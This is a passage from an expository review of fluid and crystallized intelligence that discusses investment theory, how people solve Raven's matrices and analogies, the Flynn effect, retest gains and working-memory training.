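That result is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks. Allowing for measurement error, the pupils' Gc scores at the two testings correlated 0.92, so the first scores accounted for about 85% of the differences in the second (0.92² ≈ 0.85). That left only about 15% for Gf or anything else to explain, and a sample of 341 could easily miss a small effect. The study may also have been too short, since the studies that did find an effect often ran for two years or more. However, Scherrer and colleagues quote a version of the theory in which the most recent year matters most for growing children. If that is right, a school year should have been long enough.

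The pupils also filled in a questionnaire on need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy thinking. In Cattell's theory, a trait like this directs fluid ability into learning and so should increase Gc. But pupils who scored one standard deviation above average on the questionnaire had gains in Gf about 0.38 standard deviations above average, while their gains in Gc were not significantly above average. The newer openness-fluid-crystallized-intelligence model does predict larger gains in Gf. In this model, curious people seek out more varied experiences, which improve their Gf, and Gf then improves their Gc.

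Other work suggests that Gc also helps Gf. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017) studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. People who reasoned better at the start gained more vocabulary, as Cattell would expect. But people with larger vocabularies at the start also gained more in matrix reasoning, which mutualism predicts and investment theory doesn't. One possible explanation is that someone who knows the words *symmetrical* and *alternate* may find such patterns easier to notice and keep in mind.

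Kievit and colleagues show that earlier tests of the theory disagree. In one, preschoolers' executive function (roughly, their control over attention and behavior) predicted how much their vocabulary improved over the year, but vocabulary did not predict gains in executive function. Others found no effect, an effect in only one cohort, or only the reverse effect. With results this mixed, no single study should be treated as decisive, including the one that supports mutualism. All of the studies are also observational, so a good school or a stable home might have improved both abilities.

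### How the two change together in adults

Investment theory also predicts that when adults' fluid ability falls, they should keep the skills they already have but learn new ones more slowly. People whose Gf falls fastest should therefore gain the least Gc.

Tucker-Drob, Brandmaier and Lindenberger (2019), in *Coupled Cognitive Changes in Adulthood*, emphasize that adults differ a great deal in how fast they decline. These differences make it possible to test whether fluid and crystallized abilities change together. Tucker-Drob, de la Fuente and colleagues (2022), in *A strong dependency between changes in fluid and crystallized abilities*, tested this with data from two long studies. The American study tested 5,566 people aged 18 to 99 up to eight times over periods of up to 18 years. The Swedish study tested 3,320 people aged 25 to 95 up to four times over 18 years. In both, changes in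 fluid and crystallized abilities correlated very highly, and people with larger fluid losses had smaller crystallized gains.

The older people who most need growing knowledge to make up for a failing memory gain the least of it, according to the Max Planck Society's *People with less memory loss in old age gain more knowledge*. Many psychologists had assumed that older people could make up for memory loss in this way, and Ulman Lindenberger, one of the researchers, says the findings "call for a revision of textbook knowledge".

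The result fits investment theory, but the same correlation would appear if poor health or brain damage impaired both kinds of ability, even if neither depended on the other. The size of the correlation is also uncertain. *Structure and Correlates of Cognitive Aging in a Narrow Age Cohort* followed people of nearly the same age. One general factor accounted for an average of 48% of the variation in how abilities changed, but only 30% for Gc. These shares imply loadings of about 0.69 and 0.55, so changes in Gc and in a typical other ability would correlate at only about 0.69 × 0.55, or 0.38.

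### Groups with unequal chances to learn

Kvist and Gustafsson derived a different prediction from the theory. If everyone in a population has had much the same chance to learn, differences in vocabulary, arithmetic and technical knowledge will largely reflect the fluid ability that people brought to learning them. Gf will then influence scores on every kind of test, as a general factor does, so its loading on g should be 1. Adding people who went to school in another language should lower that loading, because their low vocabulary scores are weak evidence of their fluid ability.

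The Swedish results fit this prediction. Gf's loading on g was close to 1 within each group of job seekers and clearly lower in the pooled sample. The amount of education can't easily explain the difference, since 43% of the Swedish-schooled group, 43% of the non-European immigrants and 36% of the European immigrants had at least twelve years of it.

Unequal opportunity has to affect at least two abilities to change Gf's loading on g. If the groups had differed only in their chance to learn Swedish, the part of Gc that g doesn't explain could have accounted for the whole effect, leaving Gf's loading unchanged. But the non-European immigrants also scored 1.3 standard deviations below the Swedish-schooled group on visual ability, so unequal opportunity seems to have affected more than Gc.

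Gc's loading on g was lower for the European and non-European immigrants (0.67 and 0.63) than for the Swedish-schooled group (0.80). The same reasoning may explain this difference, since the immigrants had lived in Sweden for anywhere from 1 to 31 years and their chances to learn Swedish therefore varied widely even within each group.

The test is ingenious, but it supports investment theory only indirectly. Each person took the tests at a single point in life, so the study can't show that Gf came first. Process overlap theory also predicts that Gf is the ability closest to g, and people need contact with a language to learn its words whichever theory is right. The sample was also unrepresentative, and 86% of the participants were men. Kvist and Gustafsson concede that other empirical evidence for the theory has largely been missing, and that longitudinal studies have generally not found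 the expected effect of Gf on Gc.

### What schooling and genes do to each ability

Cattell thought that schooling increases Gc, while Gf matures mostly by itself. Comparing people with more and less schooling can't test this, because more able children tend to stay in school longer. Researchers therefore look for quasi-experiments, situations where people's schooling differs for reasons unrelated to their ability, such as being born just before or just after the cut-off date for starting school.

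The Swedish army tested 18-year-old men for the draft on dates that were close to random, so some had spent more days in school than others of the same age. Carlsson, Dahl, Öckert and Rooth found in *The Effect of Schooling on Cognitive Skills* (2015) that ten more days of school raised scores on tests of synonyms and technical comprehension by about 1% of a standard deviation. At that rate, a school year of 180 days would add 0.18 standard deviations, or nearly 3 IQ points. Extra days of school did not raise scores on the spatial and logic tests, and this difference closely fits Cattell's theory.

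Other evidence is less favorable to him. Kvist and Gustafsson cite evidence that schooling also raises Gf, from a study in which Cliffordson and Gustafsson separated the effects of age and length of schooling. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each additional year of education raised scores by about 1 to 5 IQ points, with gains in every broad category of ability they examined. A few more weeks of school at 18 may improve reasoning less than a whole year does at 8, which would reconcile some of these findings. Schooling's effect on Gc is better established than its effect on Gf.

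Twin studies are a bigger problem for the theory. Heritability is the share of the differences within a group that genetic differences account for. If genes act mainly on Gf, and schooling and opportunity also add differences to Gc, Gf should be more heritable than Gc. Kan, Wicherts and colleagues (2013) combined 23 twin studies with 7,852 participants and found roughly the opposite in adults. The subtests that depended more on culture tended to be more heritable.

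One possible explanation is that genes also influence interests. A child who likes reading will read more and learn more words, and a small initial difference can grow for decades. This is compatible with investment theory, which always included interest as an input. But it means giving up Cattell's idea that inheritance matters mainly for Gf.

A weaker version of investment theory is still consistent with this evidence. People use reasoning to acquire skills, they keep these skills after their reasoning has passed its peak, and over periods of several years Gf often predicts who will learn more. The claim that Gf influences Gc but not the reverse looks wrong, or at least unsupported, and Gf is probably not the fixed biological endowment Cattell had in mind. Better measurement might settle more of these questions. Scherrer and colleagues measured Gf with five kinds of figure puzzle, and their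 Gf score was noticeably less reliable than their Gc score. Kievit and colleagues used only matrix problems. How much such results reveal about fluid intelligence depends on how people solve these puzzles.

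## How do matrix and analogy tests work, and how do people solve them?

In most tests of fluid intelligence (Gf), the test-taker works out how some figures, letters, numbers or words are related, then uses that relation to find the missing one.

### The main formats

The best-known matrix test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, by John Raven, a student of Spearman's. Each problem is a grid of figures with the bottom right one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing figure from a set of options. The Advanced version, for adults of higher ability, has 12 introductory problems (Set I) and 36 main ones (Set II). Each problem has a three-by-three grid and eight options.

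Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, studied in detail how people solve the Advanced version. They note that people can solve the first several problems in Set I just by continuing lines into the gap, like patching torn wallpaper. Most of the main problems require finding rules instead.

Cattell's Culture Fair test has four short subtests, all with figures. In the first, the test-taker continues a series. In the second, called classification, the test-taker finds the odd one out among five figures, or the two odd ones in the version that *Unravelling the tapestry* describes. The third consists of small matrices. The fourth is called conditions or topology. *Isolating the Components of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1978) gives an example in which a dot lies inside a square, outside a circle and below a line. The test-taker must choose another drawing where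 a dot could meet the same three conditions, even if the shapes have different sizes and positions.

Series can also use letters and numbers. One example from Carpenter and colleagues' study is 1 B 3 D 5 G 7 K, followed by two blanks. It helps to notice first that the numbers and the letters form separate series. The numbers rise by two, so the next is 9. The letters move forward two places in the alphabet, then three, then four, so the next is five places after K, which is P.

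A geometric analogy has the form "A is to B as C is to what?" For example, A might be a small circle inside a large square, and B a small square inside a large circle. The two shapes have swapped places, so if C is a small triangle inside a large hexagon, the answer is a small hexagon inside a large triangle.

Verbal analogies have the same form but require crystallized intelligence (Gc) as well as fluid intelligence, because people can't relate words they don't know. Sternberg used an extreme example: "Four score and seven years ago" is to Lincoln as "I'm not a crook" is to Nixon or Capone. Someone who doesn't recognize the second quotation can't work out who said it, and might reasonably guess Capone, the famous criminal, instead of Nixon.

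How much a verbal analogy tests vocabulary and how much it tests reasoning depends on the words and the relation between them. In *frugal is to extravagant as terse is to verbose*, the words are simply opposites, so most of the difficulty is in the vocabulary. An analogy with common words and a less obvious relation depends more on reasoning. Still, the age differences that Jones and Conrad found suggest that verbal analogies require a good deal of fluid ability.

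Scores on hard tests are closely related even when the tests' formats differ. Carpenter and colleagues reproduce a map of test scores from 241 high school students, on which tests with highly correlated scores lie close together. Raven's matrices and letter series both lie near the center, although one uses shapes and the other letters. Simpler tests lie further out, grouped by whether they use words, numbers or shapes. This suggests that whether a test uses words or shapes matters less as the reasoning gets harder.

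### A matrix worked in full

This matrix has the same layout as an Advanced Raven's problem, with words in place of the figures:

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|
| one circle | two squares | three triangles |
| one square | two triangles | three circles |
| one triangle | two circles | ? |

It is easiest to solve by considering shape and number separately. Each of the first two rows has one entry of circles, one of squares and one of triangles, in varying order. The third row already has triangles and circles, so it needs squares. The number rises from one to two to three across each row, so the answer is three squares. This answer also fits the columns, since each complete column has all three shapes and the number stays the same from top to bottom.

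Wrong options can show which rule someone missed. Some of the wrong options in Raven's test satisfy only part of the set of rules, and this matrix could have the following seven:

| Wrong option | Which rule it fits | Possible reason for choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Two squares | Shape only | Found the shape but copied the number to the left of the blank |
| One square | Shape only | Found the shape but ignored the number |
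| Four squares | Shape only | Added one going down the column as well as across the row |
| Three circles | Number only | Copied the entry above the blank |
| Three triangles | Number only | Found the number but took the shape from the start of the row |
| Two circles | Neither | Copied the entry to the left of the blank |
| One triangle | Neither | Copied the first entry in the row, or guessed |

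A single wrong answer is weak evidence of how someone reasoned, since a person guessing among eight options will pick each one about one time in eight. Errors over many problems are more informative. If someone repeatedly chooses options that fit one rule but break another, they are probably finding some of the rules but stopping too early.

The options can also give the answer away. Of the eight options here, four have squares and three have three shapes. No other shape or number is as common, so someone could pick "three squares" without looking at the matrix. This happens easily when a designer makes wrong options by changing one feature of the right answer.

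### The steps in an analogy

Sternberg divided the solving of an analogy into five steps and an optional sixth. In the Lincoln example, they are:

1. Encoding: reading each term and recalling what it refers to.
2. Inference: finding the relation between the first two terms (Lincoln said those words).
3. Mapping: finding what connects the first and third terms (both are quotations).
4. Application: using the relation to get from the third term to an answer (Nixon said "I'm not a crook").
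5. Justification, if no option fits exactly: deciding which one is the best.
6. Response: pressing the button for the chosen answer.

Sternberg split each trial into two parts because a person's total time on an analogy can't show how long each step takes. In the first part, people saw either nothing or the first one, two or three terms of the analogy, for as long as they liked. In the second, they saw the whole analogy, and he measured how long they took to answer.

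Suppose, using invented times, that the second part takes 3.6 seconds if people have seen nothing, 3.2 seconds if they have seen the first term, and 2.4 seconds if they have seen the first two. Encoding the first term then takes 0.4 seconds. Seeing the second term in advance saves another 0.8 seconds, and if encoding that term also takes 0.4 seconds, inference must take the other 0.4. The subtraction works only if the times of the steps add up, and Sternberg found that they roughly did.

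His best model accounted for 92% of the variation in response times for analogies made of schematic pictures, 86% for verbal analogies and 80% for geometric ones. This is good evidence that people go through something like these steps. However, the speed of the steps doesn't explain well who does best on harder tests. Carpenter and colleagues cite one study in which people who were faster at simple inferences also reasoned better, but several others found no significant link between the speed of particular steps and scores on a more complex test.

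### Watching students solve Raven's problems

Carpenter and colleagues wanted to know what else distinguishes good solvers from poor ones. In their first experiment, 12 Carnegie Mellon students solved 34 Advanced problems while talking aloud, and an eye-tracker recorded where they looked. The students made between 2 and 20 errors. Another 22 students solved 40 problems silently, half of them from the easier Standard version, and explained the rules after each answer.

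Good and poor solvers both worked in small steps. They compared two neighboring figures, then the next two, found one rule, and went back to the start of the row to look for another. In problems with two rules, students took about 10 seconds to state the first rule and 10 more to state the second. In problems with three rules, they took about 24 seconds per rule.

The students' eye movements fit this description. As the number of rules rose from one to three, the average number of times a student scanned a row rose from 7 to 25, and the average number of back-and-forth comparisons between two figures rose from 2 to 16. Harder problems took more steps, but each comparison involved about the same number of glances. The averages for three rules come from only five correct solutions, so the exact numbers are unreliable.

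Five types of rule covered all but two of the 34 problems:

| Type of rule | Example in one row | Errors in the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Constant in a row | All three figures have vertical lines, and those in the next row have horizontal ones | Adding this rule made little difference |
| Quantitative pairwise progression | One black square, then two, then three | 6% and 9% |
| Figure addition or subtraction | A circle, then a cross, then a circle with a cross inside | 17% and 13% |
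| Distribution of three values | A diamond, a square and a triangle, in any order | 29% and 25% |
| Distribution of two values | A line appears in two of the figures and is missing from the third | 56% and 42% |

In the worked matrix, number follows a progression and shape follows a distribution of three values. Progressions are probably the easiest because people can guess the rule by comparing two figures, whereas they need all three for the other changing patterns. The distribution of two values is the most abstract because people have to match something in one figure with nothing in another.

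Still, the table makes the last rule look harder than it is on its own. The error rates for the three rules above it come from problems where no other changing rule applied, while every problem in the last row had at least three or four changing rules. The number of changing rules alone accounted for 57% of the variation in error rates between problems.

Often two descriptions fit the same row. Three arrows that point to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock can be described as three different directions, or as one arrow that turns 120 degrees each time. In the 21 problems where students gave both kinds of description, they made errors 31% of the time when they described a change from one figure to the next, and 53% of the time when they only listed the values. The highest scorers described changes 3.6 times as often as they listed values, while the lowest scorers did both equally often. Describing the change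 is more useful because the solver can then work out the missing figure from a single starting point.

### Finding which parts belong together

Before people can find a rule, they have to decide which parts of the figures it applies to. Carpenter and colleagues call this correspondence finding. If one figure is a shaded square and the next contains a shaded triangle and an unshaded square, the rule might connect the two squares or the two shaded shapes.

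One especially misleading problem, adapted from Raven's test, has figures that contain rectangles, dark curves and straight lines. To solve it, people have to group these parts by direction. In each row, one figure has one horizontal part, another has two and another has three. The horizontal parts are also lines in one figure, curves in another and rectangles in another. The vertical parts follow the same two rules. The problem is misleading because most people would first look for separate rules for the rectangles, curves and lines, which don't exist.

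In problems with misleading or ambiguous groupings, the students' comments showed that they had grouped the parts wrongly, or not at all, in 74% of their errors. Some said they couldn't see a pattern even after a long search. Knowing all five types of rule would not have been enough to solve these problems.

### FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN

Carpenter and colleagues wrote two computer programs to test whether this account could explain the students' scores. FAIRAVEN was meant to perform like the median student and BETTERAVEN like one of the best. Each consists of many small instructions of the form "if these conditions hold, do this" (FAIRAVEN has 121).

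Both programs receive written descriptions, such as "diamond, with a dark vertical line", instead of the figures themselves. FAIRAVEN first matches parts that have the same name, then treats any leftover parts as matching too. It compares neighboring figures and looks for a type of rule it already has. It then generalizes the rules it found in the first two rows, applies them to the third row to construct the missing figure, and looks for that figure among the options.

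FAIRAVEN solved 23 of the 34 problems, the same as the median student, and mostly the ones that students found easier. It had three main weaknesses. It couldn't match a part with nothing, so it couldn't use the "distribution of two values" rule. If its first grouping of parts was wrong, it couldn't go back and try another. It also pursued several rules at once, which became unmanageable in problems with three or four.

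BETTERAVEN corrects all three. It can match a part with nothing, and 15 further instructions manage its goals. These break the problem into smaller goals, limit it to one rule at a time, record which goals it has reached, and let it go back after a failure. It solved 32 of the 34 problems, missing only the two that fit none of the five types of rule. The best student also made two errors.

Carpenter and colleagues concluded that people's scores differ mainly in how well they form abstract rules and manage goals. They tested this by impairing BETTERAVEN. In one version, rules displaced goals from its memory once it held more than a set number of rules. It solved 11 fewer problems when that limit was three, 8 fewer when it was four, and 4 fewer when it was five. Without the distribution-of-two-values rule, it solved nine fewer problems and scored 23, the same as FAIRAVEN.

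That result means a single missing rule can account for the whole difference between the two programs. Carpenter and colleagues reply that the rule is useless without the ability to match a part with nothing, and that the problems that need the rule also have many rules and so require good goal management. Their reply is reasonable, but the test has too few problems to separate the two abilities cleanly.

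Better evidence for goal management comes from the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The solver moves a pyramid of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before moving the largest disk, the solver must move all the others out of the way, which first requires freeing the next largest, and so on. The solver must therefore remember a chain of unfinished goals through 2ᴺ − 1 moves for N disks, or 127 moves for seven.

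Carpenter and colleagues taught 45 students a method for solving the puzzle in advance, so the students had little left to discover. Their errors on the puzzle still correlated 0.77 with their errors on Raven's test, and 0.57 among the 34 higher scorers. The correlation is surprisingly high for a test of rule discovery, and it suggests that people often fail Raven's problems because they lose track of what they have found. This is one reason some psychologists explain Gf by working memory. But the method also requires people to recognize the same arrangement in many different positions, so the correlation may partly reflect abstraction.

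The programs also differ from people. FAIRAVEN solved all the easier problems but only 10% of the harder ones, while students near the median solved 83% and 30%. More importantly, both programs start with a list of rule types and only have to recognize which ones apply. Carpenter and colleagues argue that this hardly matters for explaining differences between students, because every student described most of these rule types correctly in some problem. If so, high scores on Raven's mostly reflect the ability to find familiar kinds of relation in a confusing picture, and much less the ability to invent new kinds.

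### Building the answer or eliminating options

Richard Snow, an American psychologist who recorded people's eye movements in the 1970s, identified two ways of solving a matrix. In constructive matching, people study the grid, work out the missing figure, and look for it among the options. In response elimination, they go back and forth between the grid and the options, ruling out those that don't seem to fit.

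Researchers tell whether people build the answer or eliminate options mainly from the toggle rate, which is how often someone switches between the grid and the options per unit of time. von Gugelberg (2026), in *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests*, recorded the eye movements of 300 people and found that those who switched less often tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of −0.44). In seven earlier studies, the correlation ranged from −0.18 to −0.68. High scorers also spent a larger share of their time on the grid. *The Development of Relational Reasoning* describes a similar pattern in children, who build the answer more often and eliminate options less often as they get older.

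People also combine the two methods. They may find one rule, reject every option that breaks it, and then look for another rule. In the worked matrix, someone who notices only the number rule can reject five of the eight options, leaving one with three squares, one with three circles and one with three triangles.

Mixed strategies may explain why some researchers have found that people rely more on eliminating options as problems get harder, while others have found that they rely on it less. In von Gugelberg's study, people switched between the grid and the options less often on harder problems, but looked at the options sooner. They may have glanced at the options early to see which features varied, then returned to the grid to find the rules for those features.

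We can't tell from the correlations whether building the answer *causes* higher scores, since people who reason well may find it easier to build the answer. The best evidence that the method matters comes from a study of 425 Navy recruits that Carpenter and colleagues describe. Among low scorers, Raven's scores correlated only 0.08 with scores on a broad aptitude battery under ordinary conditions, but 0.43 when a training program discouraged methods other than analyzing the problem. Among high scorers, the training made no difference. So a low score on the ordinary test may be due to a poor method as much as to poor reasoning.

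Test designers can also make elimination harder. *Construction and Validation of the HeiQ* explains that people can easily reject options that break every rule or look unlike all the others. If each column adds a shape, for instance, they can reject any option with fewer shapes than the middle column without working out the exact rule.

### Order, scoring and time limits

John Raven used his intuition and clinical experience to rank six types of problem by difficulty. Later versions of the test ranked problems by how many people got them wrong. The data came from 2,256 British adults, including Royal Air Force recruits, students at a teacher training college and people applying to be telephone engineers. Almost every problem in Set II had a higher error rate than the one before it.

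Most of these tests give one point for each correct answer, however hard the problem. Someone who finds two of a problem's three rules but answers wrongly gets no point, the same as someone who guesses wrongly. For the Culture Fair test, psychologists add up the points from the four subtests and compare the total with the scores of people of the same age. Some tests stop early to save time. One short form of Raven's, described in *Brain-environment alignment during movie watching predicts fluid intelligence and affective function*, ends after five wrong answers in a row.

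Putting the hardest problems last makes it hard to separate the effect of difficulty from that of practice during the test. von Gugelberg and Troche (2025), in *Individual Differences in Strategy and the Item-Position Effect in Reasoning Ability Measures*, gave people the 36 main Advanced problems and found that one underlying ability did not explain their answers well. A model fit better when it included a second source of differences between people, whose influence grew from the first problem to the last. Other studies have found the same effect when problems appear in a nearly random order, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Some people may learn more about the rules from the earlier problems than others do, in which case the later problems partly measure that learning.

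Time limits vary widely. In Carpenter and colleagues' study, students had 40 minutes for the Advanced test. Another version of the Culture Fair test has four subtests, usually limited to 3, 4, 3 and 2.5 minutes, and a maximum score of 46 points. That allows about 16 seconds per point, less than the 20 seconds Carpenter's students typically took just to state the rules of a two-rule problem.

Under a strict time limit, scores depend on speed as well as reasoning. Someone who gets 24 of the first 27 problems right and then runs out of time has the same score as someone who finishes all 36 and gets 24 right, even though the first person made 3 errors and the second made 12. Error rates on the last problems of Raven's Set II are very high partly because they include people who never reached those problems.

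A time limit can have a considerable effect even when most people have plenty of time. In von Gugelberg and Troche's study, only 164 of the 210 people finished the Advanced problems within the 30-minute limit, although those who finished took just over 16 minutes on average. Leaving out the others would favor fast workers, and counting their missing answers as errors would mix speed with reasoning. The researchers repeated their analysis with fewer problems and more people and got much the same pattern, which makes their result more convincing. Because time limits can affect results, two studies that used "Raven's" with different limits may not have measured quite the same thing.

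### Is Raven's a pure measure of g?

In *Raven's is not a pure measure of general intelligence* (2015), Gilles Gignac disputed the common practice of treating a Raven's score as a measure of g. For Raven's to be a pure measure, he wrote, its scores would have to depend very strongly on g, share nothing with a narrower group of tests, such as spatial ones, beyond what g explains, and be affected by almost nothing specific to Raven's.

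Kvist and Gustafsson's Swedish data show why these conditions are hard to meet. Given Raven's loadings on Gf and visual ability, the two abilities would together explain at most (0.59 + 0.24)², or 69%, of the variation in Raven's scores even if they were perfectly correlated, so at least 31% must come from other sources.

Some of that is chance. Von Gugelberg and Troche's reliability estimate of 0.91 implies that chance accounts for about 9% of the variation in total scores on the Advanced test. If the Swedish scores were equally reliable, more than a fifth of their variation would still be specific to Raven's or due to abilities outside the model. This estimate is rough because the people and testing conditions differed, but it clearly conflicts with Gignac's third condition. The loading on visual ability conflicts with the second.

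This matters because many studies have measured intelligence with Raven's alone. Von Gugelberg and Troche point out that much of what researchers know about how intelligence relates to other mental processes and to the brain depends on only the Advanced version. If people who have solved many such puzzles do better on new ones, part of what is specific to the test may be familiarity, which people can gain at school, at work or from a book of IQ tests.

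## How far do culture and practice affect the scores?

In 1941, two years before Cattell published his theory, he and his colleagues listed seven reasons why people's scores on an intelligence test differ. Brown reproduces the list:

| Symbol | Source of difference |
|---|---|
| G | Innate general ability, perhaps from genes that set the number of brain cells |
| dG | Development of that ability by the environment since conception |
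| c | How close a person's culture and training are to the culture of the test |
| t | Familiarity with tests, or "test sophistication" |
| f | Temporary changes in ability, from tiredness for example |
| fv | Temporary changes in effort and interest |
| e | Chance |

Cattell then wrote a person's performance as a sum, with an extra term K for special abilities: P = G + dG + c + t + f + fv + e + K.

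An examiner sees only the score. If two children both score 100, one may have ten points more general ability than the other but have lost those points because she had never seen a test before. Cattell left words out of his own test to reduce the effect of culture, since a child still learning English will lose points on a verbal test however well she reasons.

### From "culture-free" to "culture-fair"

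Cattell and his colleagues compared the scores of American-born and immigrant children on four tests. They judged the Arthur Performance Test, in which children work with objects such as blocks and form boards, to be the most culture-free. Next came Cattell's own test, then the Stanford-Binet, and last the arithmetic section of a test from the American Council on Education. Arithmetic needs few words, but children have to learn it, so a test that uses little language can still depend on culture.

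Tests made of figures also depend on culture, because a child taking a matrix test has to read a grid in rows, accept that exactly one of the options is right, and work quickly for a stranger. The American psychologist Anne Anastasi argued that no test can be free of culture, since every test samples behavior and culture affects behavior. Cattell's 1949 test was originally called the "Culture Free" test and later the "Culture Fair" test. The new name implies only that the material is about equally familiar to everyone who takes the test. Even that seems doubtful when comparing grandparents with grandchildren.

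### Scores that rise with each generation

Publishers set the average IQ to 100 whenever they issue new norms, so a rise in scores stays hidden until someone scores a new generation against the old norms. James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, did this systematically in the 1980s and found large gains in many countries. Psychologists call the rise the Flynn effect.

Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples with almost 4 million people from 31 countries. Scores on fluid tests rose by 0.41 IQ points a year, and scores on crystallized tests by 0.21. At the first rate, an average person would score about 120 on the norms of 50 years earlier, higher than about 91% of that generation. This is awkward for Cattell, because the tests he thought least dependent on culture changed the most. (The difference doesn't appear in every dataset. *To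 g or Not to g?*, a study of American twins, found gains on both kinds of test but no consistent advantage for the fluid ones.)

The gains on Raven's matrices were especially large. *The Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Raven, 2000), written by the son of the test's author, compares British children's scores in 1938 and 1979. At the 5th percentile, ten-and-a-half-year-olds in 1979 did about as well as 14-year-olds did in 1938.

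Genes are unlikely to have caused the rise in scores. *A Knowledge-Based Theory of Rising Scores on “Culture-Free” Tests* (Fox and Mitchum, 2013) cites a study of 69,000 pairs of Norwegian brothers in which scores also rose within families, which a change in who has children can't explain. Schooling probably contributed, but if it were the main cause, crystallized scores should have risen most. Television and computers may train people to analyze pictures, yet fluid scores rose fastest between 1924 and 1935. In rural Kenya, scores rose by about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998, according to Pietschnig and Voracek. *IQ on the Rise* reports that the largest gains there were on Raven's matrices.

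Guessing explains a little of the rise in scores. Someone who guesses at eight problems with eight options each will gain one point on average over someone who leaves them blank. But scores were already rising before multiple-choice tests became common. Better nutrition fits some of the evidence. Fox and Mitchum object that food supplements have small effects and that diets often didn't improve when and where scores rose.

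Pietschnig and Voracek favor a theory about "life history speed", which links the gains in scores to several changes, including better nutrition, less disease, more education and smaller families. The theory fits all the patterns they checked it against, but this is weak evidence because a theory that combines so many causes can fit many different patterns.

### Learning to look for abstract relations

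Fox and Mitchum's own explanation is easier to test. They think that people born more recently have learned to look for a more abstract relation in such problems when the obvious features of the parts don't reveal one. One of their examples, with letters in place of symbols, is ACB : BAC :: TAT : CC_. Matching A with A doesn't help. The rule is that every letter on each side of the double colon occurs twice, so the missing letter is A. This rule is hard to think of here, although Fox and Mitchum remark that it is no less familiar than the one people use to sort socks.

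Their theory predicts that generations will differ most on problems whose matching parts look least alike. Answers to Raven's test from people born around 1940 and around 1990 fitted this prediction. But the group born around 1940 was also much older when tested, and reasoning declines with age.

Fox and Mitchum (2014), in *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores*, dealt with that problem by comparing how people of the same age, born 20 years apart, completed series of letters and words. The next letter in *aybycydy_* is e, and the repeated y makes the pattern easy to find. The next letter in *abbacddceff_* is also e, but the solver has to see that a, c and e play the same role, each beginning and ending a group of four. Among people with the same general level of performance, the later generation did relatively better on the more abstract series. Equal scores from two generations therefore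 needn't reflect the same mix of abilities.

### The recent reversals

The rise has slowed and, in some places, reversed. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a synthesis of earlier reviews that found falling scores in 13 countries. TheScienceBreaker's *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame* reports that both the rise and the fall in Norway appear between brothers, which again suggests an environmental cause.

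The Norwegian army has given conscripts the same test since 1954. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) found that figure matrices accounted for most of the rise in scores up to 1993, while word comprehension and arithmetic accounted for most of the later fall. Neither trend reflected a change in the general factor g. An unchanged vocabulary test gets harder as its words go out of use, and people with calculators get less practice at arithmetic, so lower scores in these two areas don't necessarily mean that young Norwegians reason worse.

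German results are harder to dismiss, because they come from a reasoning test. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, analyzed figure series completed by 19,474 students aged about 15. Scores fell by 4.7 to 5.2 IQ points per decade, but most of the fall came between 2012 and 2018, when the test also moved from paper to computer. The researchers checked that the problems related to one another in the same way in all three test years, and concluded that the decline was real. That check would detect a change that made some problems harder than others, but could miss one that made them all equally harder.

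*Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a newer analysis of more than 3,000 score changes between 1909 and 2025, found trends ranging from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30, depending on the narrow ability. It also found that many tests do not measure quite the same thing over time, which limits what the trends can show.

### Taking the test again

Retaking an ability test can raise a person's score by about as much as a population's average score rises in a decade. In 2007, John Hausknecht and colleagues combined 50 studies, with 134,436 participants in total, of people who took ability tests more than once. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations on average, or about 4 IQ points, and by more when people received coaching or took the identical test again.

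These gains seem to involve little general ability. Also in 2007, Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues analyzed 64 studies in which people retook whole test batteries. The subtests with the lowest loadings on g showed the largest gains, and after statistical corrections the correlation between loading and gain was −1.00. In South African data on Raven's matrices, they found that training helped low scorers more than high scorers and made the answers weaker indicators of g. Cattell's formula is therefore too simple. It adds a term for familiarity, but practice can also change how well the test measures everything else.

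A matrix test can still measure something important after people are coached on it. In three experiments published in 2015, Patrick Loesche, Jennifer Wiley and Marcus Hasselhorn told some people the rules of Raven's Advanced problems in advance. These people's scores still correlated strongly with working memory, and in two of the experiments the correlation was higher than for people who had to find the rules themselves. The coached scores mostly reflected how well people could apply rules and keep track of them, and much less how well they could discover them.

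Armstrong and Woodley (2013) connect these gains with the Flynn effect. They argue that modern life works like repeated testing, and note that both have an especially strong effect on Raven's matrices scores. Across 14 tests, they found a correlation of about 0.60 between how much a test depends on rules and how much its scores had risen. With so few tests, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.86.

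### Training working memory

Retaking a test improves people's scores on that test. A more ambitious idea is to try to improve fluid intelligence itself by training working memory, the capacity to hold and process information at the same time.

In 2008, Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that young adults who trained on a task called dual n-back gained more on matrix tests than people who did not train. In the task, a square appears somewhere on a screen every three seconds while a voice reads out a letter. If n is 2, the person presses one key when the square is where it was two steps earlier, and another when the letter is the same as two steps earlier. The program raises n as people improve. Training lasted between 8 and 19 days, and longer training brought larger gains.

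David Moody soon pointed out serious weaknesses in the study. Most of the trained groups had only 10 minutes for a matrix test that normally takes 45, so few people could have reached the hardest problems. The group with the least training took a different matrix test from the others, which undermines the comparison between shorter and longer training. The control group did nothing between the two test sessions, so the trained people may simply have tried harder because they expected to improve.

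Expectation can matter a great deal. In 2016, Cyrus Foroughi and colleagues recruited 50 people with two different flyers. One advertised brain training that could improve intelligence, and the other just offered course credit. Everyone did the same single hour of training, far too little to have a real effect. People who had answered the first flyer then gained the equivalent of 5 to 10 IQ points on fluid tests, while the others gained nothing. (The two flyers may also have attracted different kinds of people.)

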